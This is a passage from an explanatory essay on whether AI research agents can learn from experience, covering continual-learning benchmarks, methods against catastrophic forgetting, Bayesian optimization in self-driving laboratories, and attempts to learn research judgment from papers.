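*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) also compared agents with and without their experience from earlier tasks, using longer series of tasks and several kinds of memory. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the tasks. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names and prices that are in cents in some places and dollars in others. The fewer exploratory queries the agent needs, the higher it scores. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

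The benchmark reports how much of the possible improvement an agent achieves:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had an average gain of 25.4% over six series. When the same model had to rely on a notepad it wrote itself, its gain fell to 18.2%.

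GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history but only 7.8% with a notepad. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after every task, reached 8.6% and cost over three times as much as the full history. The study's conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems is too sweeping, because Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, reached 20.2% with GPT-5.4. Claude Code, which compacts long conversations, reached 23.9% with Sonnet 4.6 and beat every full-history system on the database.

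The test also favoured keeping the full history, because each series had only 12 to 120 tasks, which the models could mostly keep in context. The history of a project lasting months would not fit, so the models would have to rely on notes, whether good or bad. The results show that current notes lose a lot, but they don't show whether better notes would too.

### Which lessons survive being written down

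Notes preserve facts well, as long as someone keeps them up to date. An agent that has noted which table holds the electronics reviews can answer later questions about the database with fewer queries. But Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Code is probably the easiest thing to carry over, because an agent can run it again and see at once whether it works. In one forecasting series, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that a new task had the same structure as the last one, reused its program and refitted it to the new data. Its first solution had an error of 0.53, while a fresh copy of the model needed several attempts to get from 0.62 to 0.60.

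Notes can also preserve procedures, but agents may follow them too rigidly. In a task from Qin and colleagues, Opus 5 began with a large set of trial runs and had nothing to submit when time ran out. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On the next task it followed the rule, trained a small model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. A fresh copy made eight and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the experienced agent. A busy computer may have contributed to the difference, but the rule had clearly made the agent more cautious than necessary.

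Agents have more trouble recognising when an old lesson applies. Sonnet 4.6 once had 21 cards from earlier tasks, and it adopted the type of model recommended in the cards that closely matched its new dataset. It had a valid solution after 9 minutes. A copy with unrelated cards took 21 minutes, but it explored more widely and found a better model. One of the two GPT models did better on a solar power task. Its cards suggested a daily pattern every 96 measurements, but it checked the new data, found the strongest pattern at about 288 and adjusted its method.

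Agents also make the opposite mistake and ignore lessons that do apply. In one series of tasks from Asawa and colleagues, the agent estimates survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a succession of biased studies that each measure different things. This resembles research more closely than most of the benchmark's tasks do. Experts had judged the series learnable, but hardly any system learned from it. In the fifteenth study, one agent found that the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. It had seen those variables in earlier studies, but decided that the groups came from some other project and gave all 28 the same estimates.

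Weak patterns that appear only across many noisy cases may be the hardest to write down. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared edited prompts and playbooks with several ways of updating the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned from company reports year by year and predicted whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. The playbook fitted past years better but failed on future ones. The prompt method filled its instructions with generic advice on financial analysis. With a form of training that keeps the updated model close to its previous version, accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. That result calls for caution because accuracy on past years stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, and fewer future years were left to test as training went on.

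Weight updates were not better on every task. When facts changed, the prompt method worked best for learning the new ones, and the training method that had done well on share prices damaged the model's knowledge of many facts that had stayed the same. A playbook also raised a larger model's success rate on chains of three dependent steps in an email program from 32% to 47%. The better method therefore seems to depend on what the model has to learn.

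These comparisons used small models on tasks far simpler than a research project. The experiments with leading agents kept the weights fixed, so they cannot show whether those agents would have learned more from training on the same experience than they did from their notes.

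## Can a model keep learning after training without forgetting?

An agent's notes don't change its model, which stays fixed after release. Further training on the agent's experience would change the model, but could also cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities.

### How new training damages old knowledge

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts the percentage of capacity a battery cell will lose:

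loss = w₁ × pressure + w₂ × coating

Pressure is 1 for a tight holder and 0 for a loose one, and coating is 1 for coated cells and 0 for uncoated ones. The model first trains on coated cells in tight holders, which lose 10%, and ends up with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 5. It then trains on uncoated cells in tight holders, which lose 15%. Only w₁ affects the prediction for these cells, so training raises it from 5 to 15. The model now predicts the correct loss for uncoated cells in tight holders, but it predicts 20% instead of 10% for coated ones.

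The model could have fit both the old and the new data with the weights w₁ = 15 and w₂ = −5, but nothing in the new data pushed w₂ down. In a language model, different facts and skills share many of the same weights, so training on one can damage others in the same way.

Replay, an old remedy, mixes earlier examples into the new training data, which here would lead to the weights that fit both kinds of cell. Elastic weight consolidation instead estimates how much the old task depends on each weight and penalises changes to the important ones. Both weights matter equally for the coated cells. If the penalty has as much influence as the new data, w₁ stops at 10, and the model is off by 5 percentage points on both kinds of cell. The method works better in a large network, where some weights hardly affect the old task.

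A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* points out a practical drawback of replay: the network has to store something about every concept it has learned, whereas people seem to replay recent experiences and not their childhoods.

The brain may avoid the problem by using two systems. As Transformer explains, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. The brain later replays recent memories, partly during sleep, which helps move them into the cortex. A language model also has a fast store (its context window) and a slow one (its weights), but in ordinary use nothing moves from the first to the second.

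### Training on lessons the model writes itself

One way to move information into the weights is to let the model write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that trains a model to do this well. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it. For each list, SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on the statements, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. SEAL then trains the original model on the list that led to the best answers, so that the model writes more lists like that one.

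The researchers tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Without training on a passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on statements the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after the model had learned to write better ones. The 47.0% was slightly higher than the result with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages together, it reached 43.8%.

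In another test, a model with a billion weights chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20%. But the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and the battery chemist's project has none. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write the questions too, but if it has misunderstood its data, its questions might repeat the misunderstanding.

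In SEAL, a self-edit is an update that the model designs. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that improves the scaffold, so the model could change more than its training data. However, the range of possible programs is so large that such edits are hard to construct and evaluate.

### Changing only a few memory slots

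Another approach is to limit where new information goes. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a model with a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few of these for each token. When a new fact arrives, a program counts which slots the model uses for it and compares them with the slots it uses for 1,000 batches of general text. Each slot gets a score:

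score = (slot's share of lookups for the new fact) × ln(1,001 / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of general batches that use the slot. A slot used by all 1,000 batches scores zero, however important it is for the new fact. A slot that gets 5% of the lookups but is used by only nine general batches scores about 0.23. Training then updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

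The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, such as the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which taught the new facts at least as well. The score fell by 71% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights.

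*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memory layers to models that had finished their main training. Again, the sparse method caused little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

Trivia is an easy test, because an agent could look the facts up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their real goal is for agents to get better at work such as programming, which they leave for later. They found that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots. The chemist's habit of suspecting mechanical damage affects many decisions, and nobody knows whether so few slots could hold it.

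### Models that update while they read

Researchers at Google have gone further and designed models that change some of their weights during use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small memory network to a model whose other weights stay fixed. As the model reads, the memory network learns to link pieces of the text. It changes most when the text is surprising, meaning that its current guess is far off:

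Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M is the memory's weights, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the memory's error, which shows how to change them. θ controls how much the latest surprise counts, η how long earlier surprises have an effect, and α how fast old content fades. Because of η, the memory also stores ordinary text that comes right after something surprising.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. In one difficult retrieval test, the best version succeeded 95% of the time at finding a piece of information hidden in 16,000 tokens, while three rival designs never succeeded. The other tests covered language, DNA and forecasting. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

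Titans updates its weights, but the updates don't necessarily last. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies this sort of memory as a form of in-context learning, because what it has learned disappears with the context. To keep the updates, an operator would have to save the weights and reload them for the next session.

*Nested Learning* proposes a more lasting arrangement, a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. One block might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 10,000 and the slowest every 100,000. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and the fast block can partly recover it.

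According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest model with the full design, called Hope, had 1.3 billion weights. The researchers also added the blocks to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost most of their ability to translate Manchu after learning Kalamang. A version with three update speeds still translated Manchu almost as well as if it had learned nothing else.

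Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the design was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the design was enough for continual learning.

### Forgetting is only one of three problems

To learn from its own work, a research agent would have to keep its old skills, learn a lot from little data, and choose what is worth learning, but none of the four methods does all three.

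| Method | Largest model | Keeps old skills | Learns a lot from little data | Chooses what to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion weights | No, earlier passages fade | Partly, for short passages | No, people supply passages and questions |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | Mostly, after learning trivia | Partly, for single facts | No, people supply the facts |
| Titans | 760 million | Yes, the main model stays fixed | Not shown | Only by surprise |
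| Nested Learning | 8 billion | Better than standard models | Not shown | No, people supply the material |

None of the tests resembled research. No model had to run an experiment, learn from the result and do better on the next one.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Even if he is right, the other two problems would remain. Andrew Lampinen argues in an essay for Infinite Faculty that the field has focused on the wrong problems in continual learning.

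Patel is more concerned with how much a model can learn from limited experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points out that people learn to control a robot remotely with very little practice, while developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a model to fold laundry. He takes this as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning.

Choosing what to learn has received the least attention. Titans uses surprise to choose, but surprise is a poor guide in a laboratory. A corrupted instrument file is very surprising but contains no information about batteries, while the worn screw was unremarkable and turned out to matter. Liu thinks a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it is trying to solve.

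### Retraining every few weeks

A cruder approach needs no new kind of model. Every few weeks, a company could collect the records of its agents' work, keep those with good results, mix them with older training data and fine-tune the model. It would then test the new version and discard it if important abilities had declined.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model can keep learning after training without forgetting. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights were trained on large amounts of new text. With a small share of the earlier data mixed in and a carefully adjusted learning rate, they lost almost nothing on the original text. In another experiment, however, forgetting during fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. In a third, training on a series of new tasks also weakened models' safety training and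 their ability to follow instructions. Models sometimes still have knowledge they appear to have forgotten, and a little training can restore their use of it. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples.

The amount of data would matter too. Matching the 15 billion tokens used to adapt the Llama model would take 1,250 projects like the chemist's, at about 12 million tokens each. A company with agents in that many laboratories could collect that much data in four months, provided the laboratories agreed to train a shared model on their unpublished results. Pooled training would suit general lessons, such as inspecting coatings after clamping, but a note is a better place for details specific to one laboratory, such as a worn screw in its holder.

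Each laboratory could instead have its own version of the model. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. According to Transformer, this works for small changes but not for ones as large as teaching the model an entirely different subject. Running a more heavily modified model for each customer would be expensive, because providers save money by processing many users' requests together on the same weights.

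Monthly retraining might be frequent enough for slow experiments. The chemist's battery cells take 25 days to produce a result, so a model retrained once a month would hardly be out of date. An agent whose experiments finish in minutes could complete thousands between updates and would have to rely on notes to keep track of the results.

Periodic updates also let the company repeat its safety tests, whereas a continuously updating model could change between tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

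### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning on the No Priors podcast. Under a strict reading, this would require a deployed model that improves its weights through use without losing earlier abilities.

Work published up to August 2026 did not meet that standard. Early that year, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use. The April follow-up on sparse memory still tested models mainly on factual questions, and in August Patel was still waiting for a solution.

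Douglas's prediction is more accurate if notes and regular retraining count as a solution, although in tests, saved files and sessions mostly just helped agents start faster. AI companies don't publish everything they use internally, so Anthropic or a competitor may have made more progress than the published work shows. A release late in the year could still prove Douglas right.

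## Can machines learn enough from few experiments?

The battery chemist needed only twelve cells to find out why her coating failed. An AI system that remembered every earlier project would still have to decide which cells to build next, and at 25 days per result it would not have time for many bad choices. Statisticians developed methods for this problem long before language models existed. A program using them can choose each experiment based on the results so far, in some cases more efficiently than human experts. But people usually decide beforehand what the program may vary and what counts as success, and a mistake in either decision can do more harm than any single badly chosen experiment.

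### How a program picks the next experiment

In active learning, a learner chooses which data to collect. Bayesian optimization is a form of active learning that searches for the best option, such as the reaction conditions that give the highest yield of a desired product. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the result of each untried experiment. Each prediction is a bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation s, where a larger s means a less certain prediction. A rule then scores the candidates, the laboratory runs the one with the highest score, and the program updates the model with the result before choosing again.

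The most common rule, according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, b, if anything worse than b counts as zero:

EI = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − b)/s

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. A candidate can score well because its predicted result is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

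Suppose the best yield so far is 70% and two experiments are available:

| Option | Predicted yield (m) | Uncertainty (s) | Chance of beating 70% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 2 | 84% | 2.2 |
| B | 65% | 12 | 34% | 2.7 |

The program tests option B, although B will probably yield less than 70%. If B beats the record, the average gain will be 8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for A. A rule based only on the probability of improvement would choose A. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) credits Močkus, who published on the subject in 1978, with the rule that also counts the size of the improvement.

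The method needs fewer experiments because each result also changes the predictions for similar options. Suppose option C uses a catalyst much like B's. The model initially predicts a 65% yield for both, with an uncertainty of 12, and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between them. If B yields 80%, the prediction for C rises to 65 + 0.8 × (80 − 65) = 77%, and its uncertainty falls to 12 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 7.2. C's expected improvement over the new record is then 1.6 and A's is practically zero, so the program tests C next. If B yields only 50%, the prediction for C drops to 53% and its expected improvement to 0.02, so the program goes back to A. In both cases, testing B is enough to decide whether to test C next, but only because B and C really are alike. If the assumed correlation is wrong, the program will discard good options or waste time on bad ones.

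When experiments are slow, it is harder to use each result to choose the next experiment. Testing 50 battery cells one after another would take 1,250 days, almost three and a half years. Testing ten at a time would take 125 days, but the program would have to choose all ten cells in a batch before seeing how any of them turned out.

### Robots and expert chemists

Robots have used methods like these in real laboratories for more than fifteen years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls Adam, a robot scientist that studied what genes do in yeast, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues described in 2009, formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs and used active learning to decide which compounds to test. Like Eve, today's self-driving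 laboratories mostly look for the best recipe or material, without necessarily explaining why it works.

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020) describes a robot that moved around a laboratory looking for better catalysts to produce hydrogen from water. It could vary ten things about the mixture, and a Bayesian search chose the experiments in batches. After eight days and 688 experiments, it had found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. Ten variables with only three settings each would allow 59,049 mixtures, so the robot tested a tiny fraction of the possibilities. But it also ran 86 experiments a day, more in one morning than the chemist managed in four months. The sixfold gain is relative to the robot's starting mixtures, and a good human chemist might have improved on those too.

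Benjamin Shields and colleagues (2021) compared Bayesian optimization with human experts. The team first ran all 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a reaction used to produce a drug candidate. Expert chemists and engineers then played an online game in which they picked experiments and saw the real results. According to the submitted draft, quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*, the best yields in people's first batch were about 15% higher than the optimizer's, whose first picks were random. But the optimizer reached a yield above 99% every time, while only about half of the people came within 1% of the best possible yield. One referee put the number of experiments at 50, or 3% of the total. Fifty random picks would have included the single best combination only 3% of the time, although others may have been nearly as good.

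The same referee raised the serious objections that the experts and the optimizer began from different experiments, which could have favoured either side, and that nobody had repeated the reactions to check whether yields of 99% and 100% really differed. The referee also objected that the search was artificially easy, with only five variables and every answer known in advance. The published study also applied the method to two real optimization problems, which partly answers this last objection. The comparison is still good evidence that the method beats experts at this kind of task. A likely reason, which the second referee pointed out while recommending publication, is that the experts avoided unfamiliar ligands (molecules that attach to the metal in a catalyst), even where the data may have pointed towards them.

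The study also suggests that finding a good recipe takes less understanding than one might expect. Shields and his colleagues compared a program that always ran the experiment whose predicted yield was most uncertain with one that always ran the experiment with the highest predicted yield. Over 100 experiments, the first learned much more about the reaction as a whole, but the second also found good conditions for many reactions. Even the first program's model explained less than half of the variation in yields, as one of Nature's referees complained. That hardly matters to someone who only needs a high yield, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know why cells fade.

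### What people decide before the first experiment

Users of the software from this study first list the catalysts, solvents, temperatures and other conditions worth considering. In Princeton Chemistry's *Doyle Lab Creates Open-Source Software To Optimize Reactions*, Shields says this is where human intuition comes in, because "you have to choose the space". For the comparison with experts, the team used its own knowledge to pick 12 ligands for the list. If the list had contained no good ligands, the optimizer would have found the best of the bad ones.

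On day 1, the battery chemist might have listed the electrolyte's water content, the thickness of the coating and the charging speed. She would not have listed clamping pressure, because she didn't suspect the holders. A program working from her list would have treated the better result from the loosely clamped cell as random variation, as she did at first. When the two cells with the thicker coating short-circuited, it would have recorded two failures and avoided thick coatings from then on. Its data would not have included the ring of cracks, the most useful thing she learned from those cells.

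She could have listed more variables, but each additional one with three settings triples the number of combinations, and the program needs data to find out which variables matter. One of Nature's referees doubted that a program could do this reliably when it starts from five random reactions and describes each with hundreds of numbers. With only twelve cells, the program could tolerate even fewer irrelevant variables.

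The objective causes a different problem. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* notes that expected improvement assumes an experiment is valuable mainly because its own result might beat the record. That assumption doesn't fit the chemist's last batch of seven cells. She built three of them in tight holders, expecting them to do badly, because she needed them for comparison. An optimizer set to reduce fading would have put all seven in loose holders as soon as those looked better. It might have solved her practical problem without answering her question.

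A program can instead choose experiments that distinguish between hypotheses, as Adam did, which is closer to what the chemist wanted. But it can only choose among the hypotheses it has. Suppose it starts with two, that water causes the fading (60% likely) or that heat does (40%). Very dry cells have a 10% chance of fading as before if water is the cause, and a 90% chance if heat is. When the dry cells do fade, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of water to 14% and raises that of heat to 86%. The calculation is correct, but heat is also the wrong answer. The program's designers could add "something else" as a third hypothesis, and its probability would rise if the other two kept failing. The laboratory would then know to look for another explanation, but it wouldn't know where to look.

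### A yeast laboratory that follows up its own results

King's newest system goes further. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines robots, language models and logical reasoning to study yeast. It searches a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, such as which strains cope badly with a certain chemical. A regression then links the patterns to measured amino acid levels in thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that cells with less arginine are more resistant to caffeine.

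For each amino acid, the system picks the hypothesis with the strongest statistical link, and a language model designs an experiment to test it. In this case the robots grew yeast with caffeine, with arginine, with both, and with a different amino acid as a control. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53%. Adding arginine reduced it by 19% per millimole per litre beyond what the two substances did separately. The control amino acid had a smaller effect, which supported the hypothesis.

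Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine hypotheses. The effect on the yeast's resistance went in the predicted direction in three cases and in the opposite direction in three, and there was no clear effect in the other three. Guessing would also get the direction right about half the time, so these few tests can't show that the system predicts better than chance. The three correct predictions are strengthened by controls, which indicated that each effect was specific to the substance under test. Some failed predictions were also useful. For example, lysine was predicted to make yeast more sensitive to high concentrations of sugar, but it strongly protected the cells. The researchers could measure how much the elaborate method of choosing hypotheses contributes by running the same number of tests on randomly chosen pairs of amino acids and chemicals and counting how many interact.

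The system saves experiments by reusing data from earlier ones. For example, its database already had the data to test a hypothesis about proline and formic acid, because proline had been a control in an earlier experiment. The data did not support the hypothesis, so the hypothesis could go to the bottom of the list without any laboratory time. This reuse is possible because the database describes every hypothesis and result in the same formal vocabulary.

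It also followed up an unexpected result, that glutamate made yeast more resistant to formic acid rather than less. The robots had measured many other substances in the cells, so a second regression could be used to look for ones that predicted growth in formic acid. The strongest candidate the laboratory had in stock was aminoadipate, which was not among the 16 amino acids in the original hypotheses. Adding it partly protected the yeast, but the result is harder to interpret because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic on their own. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this protective effect before.

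This partly answers the question about search spaces, since it shows that a system with broad enough measurements can add to its own list of hypotheses from a handful of experiments. The new hypothesis still had the same form as the old ones, that more of some substance changes the yeast's resistance to some chemical. But adding glutamate sometimes failed to raise the amount of glutamate inside the cells, which undermined the assumption behind those hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that the cells had turned it into other substances that caused the effects, and suggest measuring how fast substances flow through the cell as well as how much of each is there. That would be a bigger change, because it describes the problem in a new way, and the researchers proposed it rather than the system.

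The system's knowledge would be hard to carry over to another field because its vocabulary, robots and measurements are all specific to yeast, though Brunnsåker and colleagues expect to be able to add other kinds of biological data with little effort. According to *Virtual Laboratories* (2025), even the best robot scientists carry out narrowly defined tasks, and each new discipline requires a lot of work on automation. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that King thinks human scientists are still essential for setting priorities, judging the broader meaning of results and overseeing the ethics.

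### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

An engineer who had never seen the chemist's project might guess that a tight holder can crack a brittle coating. A purely statistical model has no information about cells beyond its variables and data, so it could not predict this. Language models might supply this background knowledge, since their training text includes the textbooks the engineer learned from.

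Language models could first help the program judge which experiments are alike. Chemists usually describe molecules to a statistical model with hand-picked numerical properties, but these don't always apply to every candidate. *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) notes that the properties used for ligands that attach to a metal at one point only partly fit ligands that attach at two, and that some mixtures of ingredients share no meaningful properties. The paper proposes describing each reaction in words and having a language model turn the description into a list of numbers. The language model is also fine-tuned so that reactions with similar results get similar numbers. If this works, results from one family of chemicals could inform predictions about another, which is a modest form of carrying understanding across problems.

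A language model could also supply background information that nobody has quantified, as in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), or choose the experiments itself. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) assesses recent reasoning models in the second role and judges them effective.

The outcomes of all 1,728 reactions in the comparison with experts are public, as are many other standard test sets, so a language model that does well on them may have seen the answers in training. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would do on reactions nobody has run, which are the kind that matter to a research laboratory.

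Knowledge of chemistry also doesn't come automatically with a large model. In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) found that language models could make Bayesian optimization over molecules more efficient, but only after training on data from the field. Models have become much stronger since then, so general training may now provide more of the necessary knowledge. But the more recent work on reactions used fine-tuning, which suggests that researchers still see a benefit in specialised training.

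Prior knowledge can also do harm if it makes a program underestimate its uncertainty. In the earlier example, the program chose option B because its predicted yield of 65% had an uncertainty of 12 percentage points. If a language model gave the same prediction with an uncertainty of 5 points, B's expected improvement would fall from 2.7 to 0.4 and the program would test A instead. It might never discover that B could yield 80%. The experts in the online game seem to have made a similar mistake with unfamiliar ligands. A language model may well inherit their preferences, because it learns from papers by chemists who share them.

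Prior knowledge helped most at the start of the game. People were ahead after the first batch, but the optimizer was ahead at the end. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the early lead that agents got from their saved work also faded. In both cases, further results made up for a lack of experience. The chemist had only three batches in four months, so a good first guess would have been worth much more to her than to a robot that runs 86 experiments a day, and a bad one would have been harder to recover from.

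The hardest step is thinking of a variable that is missing from the list. A language model with access to the chemist's lab book could have read about the worn screw and the ring of cracks and suggested testing the pressure. Current models seem well able to do this, provided someone has written both observations down. It is less certain that an agent would do it unprompted in the middle of a project. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly narrowed their claims instead of looking for a new explanation. A statistical model could at least have helped them avoid giving up hypotheses after weak tests, because it estimates how uncertain each prediction still is.

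The Chalmers system already combines the two approaches, but its language models only designed experiments and suggested mechanisms, while the logic program and the regression produced the hypotheses. The researchers say they made too little use of the suggested mechanisms. When Brunnsåker and colleagues tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused an increase with a decrease or misread how the conditions fitted together. The chemist's explanation also combined conditions, since the coating cracked only under pressure and the cells faded only once it had cracked.

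## Can judgment about what to research be learned from papers?

A statistical program can plan experiments efficiently once someone has decided what to vary and what to aim for. Making those decisions well takes what researchers call taste, which includes at least four abilities: choosing a problem, predicting which experiment or method will work, judging how important a result would be, and knowing when to stop. The battery chemist needed all four. She decided the fading cells were worth months of work, expected clamping pressure to make a difference, judged that an explanation would matter more than a slightly better cell, and dropped the water hypothesis after one batch.

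These abilities don't always go together. Someone can predict the results of experiments very well and still spend a career on unimportant questions. A good score on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others, and most tests of AI cover only one or two.

### What papers contain and what they leave out

The best argument for learning taste from papers is that there are so many of them. A scientist might take part in a few dozen projects during a career, whereas *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew its training examples from 2.1 million papers. The literature also contains ready-made judgments of research, such as which method scored higher on a test, which journal accepted the work and how many later papers cited it.

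But papers leave out much of what an experienced researcher knows. If the chemist published her results, she would describe the seven cells in tight and loose holders. She might give the dry electrolyte a sentence, but she probably wouldn't mention the two short-circuited cells, although the cracks in them gave her the idea. Readers would learn which experiment worked but not why she chose it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought some of this knowledge was impossible to write down. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought scientists find good problems in a similar way, by sensing a connection they can't yet state. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described how an apprentice learns such skill by watching and imitating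 a master, picking up rules that even the master doesn't consciously know.

Polanyi's argument counts against turning taste into a set of instructions. It counts less clearly against machine learning, because a language model, like an apprentice, can learn from examples without being given the rules. However, papers mostly present finished work, so a model trained on them misses most of the failed attempts and changes of mind that an apprentice sees.

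### Predicting which experiment will work

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called BrainBench, which pairs each of 200 recent abstracts with a version that has a different result. Language models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the passages that differed, so they must also have used the background and methods.

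The models are unlikely to have done well on BrainBench by favoring fashionable topics, because both versions of an abstract have the same topic. But scientists write abstracts after they know the result, so the background may hint at it. The models may also rely on statistical patterns that have little to do with how a scientist reads, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well. And BrainBench tests whether a model can tell how a given experiment turned out, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiment to run.

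Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, came closer to that decision. Their system took descriptions of two AI methods and predicted which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. Using methods and results from conference papers, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search papers from before June 2024, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer method. A prediction counted only if the system picked the same method when the order was reversed. The system was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right about half the time.

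On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system got 64.4% right. Panels of five experts, most of whom had published on the topic, got 48.9% right by majority vote, about what guessing would get. The system's lead is only seven pairs, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. Still, the experts' experience evidently didn't help them much in predicting these results from a description.

Fashion affects benchmark results less than citations, because a benchmark measures whether a method works. But researchers seldom publish a new method that does worse than an older one, so the system could have learned to pick whichever idea seemed newer. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also didn't lower its accuracy much.

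A more serious limitation is that nearly all the ideas had appeared in published papers, whereas a research agent has to sort through many that would never be published. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 pairs, each consisting of an unpublished idea and a standard method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the unpublished ideas failed, always choosing the standard method might also have worked well.

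In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on results from public leaderboards for language tasks. It got 77.1% of new pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But on other kinds of task, such as speech synthesis, no version of the model reached 50%. Random answers would score 25%, because a prediction again had to be right in both orders. The model did well above that, but so did GPT-5, which scored about the same without special training.

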